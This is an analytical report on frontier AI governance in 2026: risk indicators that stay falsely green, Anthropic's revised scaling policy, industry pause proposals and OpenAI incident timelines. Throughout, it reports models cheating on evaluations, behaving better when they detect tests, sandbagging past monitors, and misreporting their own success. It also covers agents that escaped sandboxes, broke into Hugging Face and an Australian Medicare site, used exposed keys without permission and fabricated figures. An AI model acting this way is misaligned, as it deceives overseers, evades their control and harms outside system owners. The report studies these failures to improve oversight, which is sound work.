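A dashboard that showed only the standard result would have given little cause for concern. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. But under the standard rule, a model that cheats more gets a lower score and so looks less dangerous. METR had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The dashboard should have shown the cheating rate separately. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score.

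METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged, from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not reach Critical in self-improvement. The trend is weak evidence for this, because the exceptional models that evaluators worry about would depart from it. The conclusion has held up so far, though. OpenAI tested the stronger GPT-6 Astra in September and did not class it even as High in self-improvement.

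### Models that recognise a test

A false green is a reading that stays below its alert level even though the risk is above it. A model can cause one by behaving better when it thinks someone is testing it.

Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed evaluation awareness in 1–2% of cases. In an experimental OpenAI reinforcement learning run, the share reached 20.6%. The figures come from different companies' models, so they don't show a trend within one model. The causal evidence is more worrying, because covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it.

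Models can also recognise tests without saying so. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. For every type of ordinary test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations.

Two later studies compared models' behaviour with and without awareness of being tested. *SayDo* (2026) put models in control of simulated robots and checked whether their reasoning mentioned a possible test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) told Anthropic's models, in one added line, that they were in a benchmark.

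| Model | What the researchers counted | Model suspects or knows of a test | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Unsafe episodes in robot control | 24% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Runs with cheating | 53% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Runs with cheating | 7% | 34% |

The first row shows only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes. peralice's result comes from an experiment, but it was a quick one on a single artificial task, and the post calls the result very tentative. If the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating almost fivefold, while the same test would have been nearly accurate for Fable 5.1.

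Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). What the models thought the test measured mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference.

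An awareness rate on its own is therefore a poor indicator. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues for reporting what models think a test is for, because different beliefs affect behaviour differently. cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audit found that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or nothing in the safety report on whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

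For each new model, a board needs to know the test result minus the result in comparable real use. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Somewhat reassuringly, it also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so a flawed test can still rank models.

### Reasoning that reveals less

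Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work only if that reasoning is informative. According to The Stack, GPT-6 Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed and the monitors didn't notice.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. Results on its other alignment tests improved.

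The drop in monitorability should appear beside Astra's halved count of misalignment flags, because the count depends on what the monitors can see. If the monitors caught 80% of serious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol but only 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean no improvement at all. (The percentages are invented.)

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating and concealment reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had caught and reported them. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. By November there were such models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* relays results from the testing company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Better training may well explain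 Astra's low rate, but developers should check the detector before treating a sudden drop in a misbehaviour indicator as an improvement.

### Watermelon reporting

People also produce false greens. In watermelon reporting, a project's reported status is green while the work underneath is red. The best evidence of this comes from software projects.

*The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) surveyed project managers about how often and how strongly they biased their status reports. About 60% of reports were biased, and optimistic bias was twice as common as pessimistic bias, so about 40% of all reports were more optimistic than the manager's own view. The paper estimated that only 10–15% of the biased reports were accurate, because the manager's pessimism happened to cancel out a mistake. The managers were describing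 their own behaviour, so the true share of optimistic reports could be higher.

Other surveys suggest when biased reporting is worst. *Biased project status reports* surveyed 91 information systems professionals who had worked on government systems and found more bias in projects that were large, important and short of controls. A frontier model launch is both large and important. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, in which those with a greater appetite for risk or higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport. How selectively managers report also depends on the executive's power, their trust in the executive and how well the executive communicates.

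Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect", a term used in *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*. The effect compounds with each handover, and at OpenAI a reading can go through three between the testers and the board's committee. If half of the 40% of reports that are optimistic turn a red reading into a green one, each handover loses 20% of the reds, and only 51% of them reach the committee (0.8³). A speak-up channel helps because it skips these handovers.

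### Targets and limits that spoil an indicator

A sales target made a metric unreliable at the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank judged its retail business partly by how many products each household held, a measure of cross-selling, and pushed staff to reach eight. Employees met their quotas by opening accounts that customers had not requested. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, announced that staff had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised.

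The bank had a better indicator in the number of people it had dismissed for such sales. An investigation for the bank's independent directors found in 2017 that board members had left a May 2015 briefing believing this number was about 230. They learned from the September 2016 settlement that it was about 5,300.

Frontier developers could repeat this mistake even with good intentions. OpenAI's September guidelines propose that performance reviews for the leaders of a training run take incidents into account. This is sensible if the reviews reward prompt and honest reporting, but if they reward a low number of alerts, the leaders will have a reason to narrow the definition of an alert.

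Executives can also keep an indicator permanently green by choosing a limit that nothing will reach. A containment limit of "one confirmed break-in at another company" would have stayed green through OpenAI's warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, and turned red only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Before approving a limit, a board should ask when it would have turned red in past incidents and near misses, and how often staff expect the alert level to be reached. If they expect about one alert a year, three years without any would happen by chance only 5% of the time (e⁻³), so somebody should find out whether the level is too high or the detector is broken.

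### Testing the countermeasures

Giving internal auditors the raw records guards against both kinds of false green. When peralice skimmed the runs of Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account made the grader look wrong. Peralice then read the code more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent marked a set of tests as converted after deleting one it couldn't convert. If a weekly status report draws on 50 independent sessions, the chance that an agent seriously misrepresented its success in at least one of them is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

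Auditors can check a random sample of green readings instead of all of them. If 5% are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong reading. But auditors have to test the facts underlying the readings. Wells Fargo's internal auditors had generally judged the controls on sales abuses effective, and they would have learned more by phoning a sample of customers. An AI company's auditors could rerun a sample of tests and recalculate the reading from the logs.

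Outside evaluators help if they can report to the board without the executives' approval. METR did its June evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions, but noted that OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

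Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a better arrangement, which began in December. For six weeks, the non-profit's staff can examine some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, along with the models' raw reasoning. The complete report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI still approves the staff, decides on access and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the public version. Transluce also may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee will be the only independent reader of those findings, which may be the most important. This restriction would have covered the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

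A company should also fix its definitions before it sees the results. Williams and colleagues had a new model continue real conversations from an earlier one, counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at measurements from real use. Freezing the predictions exposed a large miss on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2. Overall, their method did no better than assuming that rates would not change, though it did beat that assumption for kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. They had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, so this was not quite a forecast.

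METR followed its standard rule and still got a number it did not trust, so fixed definitions do not guarantee a good reading. The company should keep the fixed rule for the headline figure, so that nobody can pick the most convenient figure, and report the results under other reasonable rules beside it.

Suppose a company had set a limit of 30 hours for the time horizon. The standard result of 11.3 hours is below it, but its range extends to 40 hours, so the company should record the status as "cannot tell". It needs a planned response to that status, such as treating the model as over the limit until a second test, due within two weeks, settles the matter. Without a deadline, the company could use the uncertainty as an excuse to wait. If the status comes up every time, the company needs a better test, for example one with longer tasks.

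The last countermeasure is to count the incidents that happened while an indicator was green. To interpret the count, the board also needs to know how often the indicator was green. Suppose an indicator was green for 80 of 100 weeks and on alert for 20, and the company had ten containment incidents. If eight happened in green weeks, the rate was one per ten weeks in both states, and the indicator was uninformative. If only two happened in green weeks, incidents were 16 times as frequent during alerts (8/20 against 2/80). Serious incidents are rare, so the company should also count near misses. It should repeat the calculation whenever its detection improves, and add a new test after each incident in a green week. OpenAI found that when models improved on tests built from real failures, they also behaved more safely after release.

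The count should cover outside assessments too. In its post of 26 June, METR listed OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments" as a reassuring practice. That evening, agents took administrator control of an OpenAI software service during cyber tests that the behaviour monitors did not cover.

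## Fixed or discretionary escalation: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Even when a risk indicator is reliable, a developer has to decide how much discretion executives should have once it reaches its threshold. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised from 2023 to hold a model back until the right safeguards were in place. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

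### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of framework, and 11 others have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic summed up its promise as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

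| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties levels of capability to required safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces prescribed tests with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, and lengthens the interval between evaluations from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research in two |
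| 2.2 | May 2025 | Exempts more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise and adds risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

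Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, with the same sections as version 3.0.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk low if every developer adopted them, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise, it relies on three instruments:

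- **Risk reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes its view of the overall risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version leaves out information that outsiders need to judge it.
- **A safety roadmap.** Its targets are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.
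- **Named approvals.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and make the final decision on development and release. They then inform the board and the trust. If the argument for going ahead leans heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report too.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards. The first promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

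### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the risk to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded in February that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a future model had crossed a threshold, and that it had found lists of required controls "overly rigid".

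Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The text had also always included a warning that the company might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The blogger thezvi replied that many people had relied on the old promises in making important decisions. For outsiders, the purpose of the old levels was to bind Anthropic, or at least to make it admit when it had not kept its commitments. Version 3.0 instead calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. Anthropic itself judges that argument, and thezvi expects that a company can always convince itself if enough money or prestige is at stake.

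thezvi also complains that nothing in version 3.0 has to happen before a release. That goes slightly too far, because the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant development and release decisions. But the policy does not specify any evidence that would oblige the officer to refuse.

GovAI is more sympathetic and prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. This is right about a promise that the company already expects to break, but a promise can also change what a company does, because breaking it is embarrassing. When Anthropic dropped its promise, it had to publish the new text, and thezvi cites a *TIME* headline about the lost "flagship safety pledge". Anthropic could have dropped an internal guideline without anyone outside noticing.

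### The case for fixed rules

A company that sets a rule early does not yet know what it will have to give up to follow it. By the time a model crosses a threshold, the company has paid to train it, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to launch. Anthropic now also has public shareholders, after raising $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation on record.

Setting rules early also makes teams prepare. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the policy's past successes and hopes the roadmap will have the same effect. Its effect will probably be weaker, because a team that misses a public goal has to explain itself, whereas missing a required safeguard would have delayed the model.

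Outsiders can plan around a published rule, and rivals who know when a company will stop have less reason to fear stopping first. According to InfoCom, OpenAI paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Fixed rules also make breaches visible. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right about the three days. But the delay was a clear breach because the policy set a deadline, and nobody can show as clearly that a company has breached a duty to argue strongly.

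### The case for discretion

Thresholds written early can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own online. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. If the rule had been fixed, the company would have assigned scarce security staff to the wrong danger.

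The company that decided the safeguards were unnecessary would also have had to pay for them. Unless outsiders can see the evidence behind such a change, they cannot tell whether it corrected a mistake or was merely convenient for the company.

Vague wording can make a trigger unreliable. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Five weeks later, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI.

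METR's estimate does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR compared the pace with the previous year's, not with that of 2018–2024, and it looked only at well-specified tasks. AI also explains only part of the speed-up. If the policy had required an automatic stop at "a doubling", people would have disagreed about what had doubled.

The argument about rivals is the hardest to check because it depends on what other companies would do during a pause. It is strongest when a careless rival is only weeks behind, but every company can make it by describing the others as careless. Anthropic's requirement that the board and the trust approve decisions based on marginal risk is a sensible safeguard, although both bodies belong to the company that wants to go ahead.

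### What the pauses of 2026 prove

Developers have paused or delayed work at their own discretion. OpenAI paused three times after its agents escaped their test environments, and it says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic, which no longer had a general promise to pause, delayed the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had caused the delay.

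Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because US developers are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese developers seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. Small-scale research continues, so the delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress.

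These decisions refute the claim that companies never stop unless a rule forces them to. They don't show that discretion is reliable, for several reasons:

- The public sees the stops but few of the occasions on which a company considered stopping and carried on. OpenAI's investigators found some of those occasions only after the Hugging Face attack.
- OpenAI's pauses came during a public scandal, when continuing also had a price. Nobody knows what the company would do after a quiet near miss.
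- The companies themselves estimate the cost. OpenAI also used the cost of its pause as an argument for common standards, so it had a reason to stress it.
- Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The same essay described how Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software, which may have pleased them more.
- A company that sets its own conditions for resuming can also relax them. Anthropic will decide in January whether its own improvements are good enough.

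OpenAI's August decision also shows that a fixed rule does not remove discretion. The company halted only part of the work on Astra, although a literal reading of its framework called for a full halt.

### A stop by default

A company can combine the two approaches by making the stop automatic and the restart a decision. The numbers in this version are invented:

1. When a reading reaches its limit, or staff cannot tell whether it has, the activity that it covers stops within four hours. Nobody has to approve the stop.
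2. Only the chief executive may lift it, in a signed note that gives the reading, the reason for continuing, the evidence and an expiry date.
3. The board's safety committee receives the note within 24 hours and can reverse the decision.
4. The company publishes the note within 90 days, without details that would help attackers.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy already has named approvers, notice to the board and published reasoning, so it mainly lacks the first step. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts has the first step, but it covers alarms about breached security boundaries, not test scores or launch reviews.

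Whether the default is worthwhile depends on how much it improves decisions. Suppose readings cross their limits 20 times and four of the crossings are dangerous. A full stop lasts two weeks. Without the default, executives stop three of the four dangerous activities and four of the 16 harmless ones. Under the default, every activity stops while the executives take three days to make the same judgements.

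| Rule | Dangerous activities that continue | Weeks lost on harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| Every crossing means a full stop | 0 of 4 | 32 |
| Executives decide while work continues | 1 of 4 | 8 |
| Stop by default, then executives decide | 1 of 4 | 13 |

The default loses five more weeks than discretion, and in this table it prevents only three days of one dangerous activity, so it needs another advantage to be worthwhile. One plausible advantage, though hard to prove, is that executives judge better when they have three days, must sign their names and know that the public will read their reasons.

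The default's other advantage is more certain. The table assumes that executives hear about every crossing, which was not true at OpenAI in June. If they hear about only half, discretion stops an average of 1.5 of the four dangerous activities. The default still stops three, because nobody can resume work without the chief executive's signature.

### Two tests of the rule

If the limit had been one successful connection from a sealed test to the internet, the rule would have stopped OpenAI's cyber tests on 26 May. After the alert of 27 June, the on-call team could not have let the run continue, and the board's committee would have learned within a day of any decision to restart.

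The rule might not have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests too early. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service after 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The chief executive could have truthfully signed a note saying that engineers had repaired the service, and agents would still have reached the internet again the next day. The note should therefore name someone outside the team who tried to break the repair and failed. A second crossing of the same limit within 90 days should also require the committee's approval before work resumes. A 30-day window would have missed the June alert by two days. All of these proposals benefit from hindsight, since it is easy to choose the right limit after an incident.

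GPT-6.2 Astra is a test case in which no disaster occurred. OpenAI released it in November despite a decline in honesty, weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar problem. A limit of "no worse than the best earlier model on honesty" would have stopped the release by default. OpenAI could have lifted the stop the same week with a note comparing the two models' scores and explaining why the new problem was milder. The model would probably still have shipped in November, but outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both models.

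This case also shows how false alarms could weaken the rule. If a company applies such a limit to 20 separate alignment tests, and chance alone makes a model look worse on each test 5% of the time, 64% of harmless releases will trigger a stop (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chief executive would soon sign the notes without reading them. With only two tests, the share falls to about 10%. The board should also track how often the chief executive lifts a stop. If it happens 19 times out of 20, either the limit is wrong or the signature has become a formality.

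### Attempts at common limits

A company loses less by stopping development if its rivals must stop too. In September, OpenAI's *ai policy window* called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Several attempts to set such standards followed before the end of 2026.

| Attempt | What triggers action | Who outside the company could force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | A problem that the company's own team or auditor finds | Nobody |
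| Paris call, November | Systems that "go awry" | Nobody so far |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Thresholds based on perplexity and other tests | Left open |
| Amodei's proposal, 30 November | Capability thresholds without matching safeguards | A government authority |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator and an independent board committee that must ensure problems are fixed. These layers would be a good way to escalate a warning. But the accord prescribes no common auditor or testing method, and Business Standard's account mentions no risk level at which a company must stop. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility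 Accord* (2026) that the president called the approach "self-policing".

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it is also working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

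Six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the Paris call, in which the companies promise some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the pledges.

#### Perplexity and monitorability

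On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* built on this idea. According to A News, the company wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It proposes to measure capability by perplexity and other tests.

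Perplexity comes from the probability that a model gives to each token of a text. The lower the probability of the token that actually follows, the greater the model's surprise, which researchers measure in bits:

perplexity = 2^(total surprise in bits ÷ number of tokens).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

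Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that perplexity depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total surprise of 3,000 bits. One laboratory's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens, so its model has a perplexity of 2³ = 8. The other laboratory's software splits it into 1,500 tokens, so its model has a perplexity of 2² = 4. A common threshold of 5 would apply only to the second laboratory, although the models are equally good.

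Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this. If the text has 6,000 characters, both models have a surprise of half a bit per character. The laboratories would still have to use the same text and prove that none of them had trained on it. An independent body could keep a secret text and run every model on it, which would also answer the objection that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. Perplexity would still not measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

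A strict version of OpenAI's monitorability condition might have delayed GPT-6 Astra, for which the company reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. But the condition needs a pass mark, and a company with a finished model has an interest in setting a low one. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

#### Amodei's five principles

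A few hours before OpenAI's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mynavi News gives the details:

- Developers must assess risks before they start to train a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
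- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and the authorities can block a release, internal use or training.
- Independent evaluators work inside companies with access close to an employee's.
- After a large jump in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses the new model to improve the next generation. The authority can extend the wait.
- The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

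The last principle would put into law much of what Anthropic gave up as a company in February. This fits Anthropic's reasoning, because a rule that binds every American developer removes the fear of domestic rivals, though not of Chinese ones. Unlike a test-based limit, the waiting period gives researchers time to find dangers that the tests missed. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version lasting 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants in law. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for security and safety research.

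thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that the requirements would bite. A company that wanted to game a mandatory risk report could do so, and thezvi points out that Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance document for California's law alongside its own policy. Others want a harder limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

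Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a federal law to become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Any bill they pass would still go to President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation.

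## Speed: the Medicare portal case, release cycles and reporting deadlines

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Even a well-chosen escalation threshold is of little use if a company learns of its own incidents this late.

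The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, which it should have done from published statistics. Instead, it found a way into the non-public part of the site, ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

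OpenAI's agents also queried the systems of three other Australian bodies, with varying success. At the Victorian health department, they found and used an exposed access key. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests the Medicare case could be the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

### Where the time went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The table uses Australian time, in which the break-in happened early on 19 June.

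| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Break-in, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has documented it, 12 August at the latest | 54 days |
| Internal escalation and outside notice | 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September | 29 days |
| Wait in the inbox | 10 September, 2:42 am | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 35.5 hours |
| Confirmation by the agency | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
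| Escalation within the government | 15 September | The Prime Minister's office knows, 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more because it combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.)

Detection took almost two thirds of that time, and no alarm prompted it. OpenAI began searching its old logs after the attack on Hugging Face, which it connected with its own agents on 20 July, so nobody was looking for this kind of incident for the first 31 days. The search took at most another 23 days, although it covered "billions" of runs. Without the July attack, the Medicare case might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

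The next 29 days are harder to divide, because OpenAI has not published when its security team told executives. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that the break-in did not come up. Either nobody had briefed Altman or he chose not to raise it. An internal escalation rule would fix the first problem, but the second needs a deadline for telling outsiders. The Next Web relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had also known for weeks, and said nothing, about the dormant wiki that the company's agents had filled with posts.

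The notice went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This was close to OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, under which the preferred contact is the security email address of whoever runs the affected software. Emailing a security contact makes sense when a researcher finds a flaw in someone else's product, but here OpenAI's model had already used the flaw to get in.

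The email announced a "security vulnerability", so it looked like any other tip. According to Tom's Hardware, Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The Australian side was also slow. Its systems had not detected the break-in, and the news took nine days after the email arrived to reach the Prime Minister's office.

### What OpenAI admitted and promised

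OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Kwon repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes his lesson that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice to affected parties, regular updates and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025.

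Kwon said OpenAI's new real-time monitoring of training had allowed it to respond faster to another hack, in New South Wales. OpenAI alerted the state government to that hack within 48 hours, though it is unclear from KBC's account whether the 48 hours began with the hack or with its discovery. The monitoring matters most for the first stage of the delay, before a hack is discovered, and the promise to notify early matters most for the second, between discovery and notification.

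The Medicare notice was wrong about credentials even after four weeks of preparation. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement that IT-Online summarises, 18 days later, lists them among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI could just as well have sent a provisional notice in August and corrected it later. An early notice should list what the company doesn't yet know, so that the recipient doesn't take a lack of evidence so far as confirmation that nothing was accessed.

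OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, along with six reports of other incidents. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

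The only track without a timetable is the one for incidents with an outside victim. OpenAI has a good reason to publish these later, since a public report could lead attackers to an unfixed flaw. But that doesn't justify delaying the warning to the victim. A company could commit to warning the owner of the affected system privately within 24 hours, and publish once the owner has fixed the flaw.

### A warning sign in May

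The framework's first reports contain a precursor of the Medicare case. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists an incident that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. A model answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made some up. Twenty-five days later, another agent with a routine research question broke into the Medicare site.

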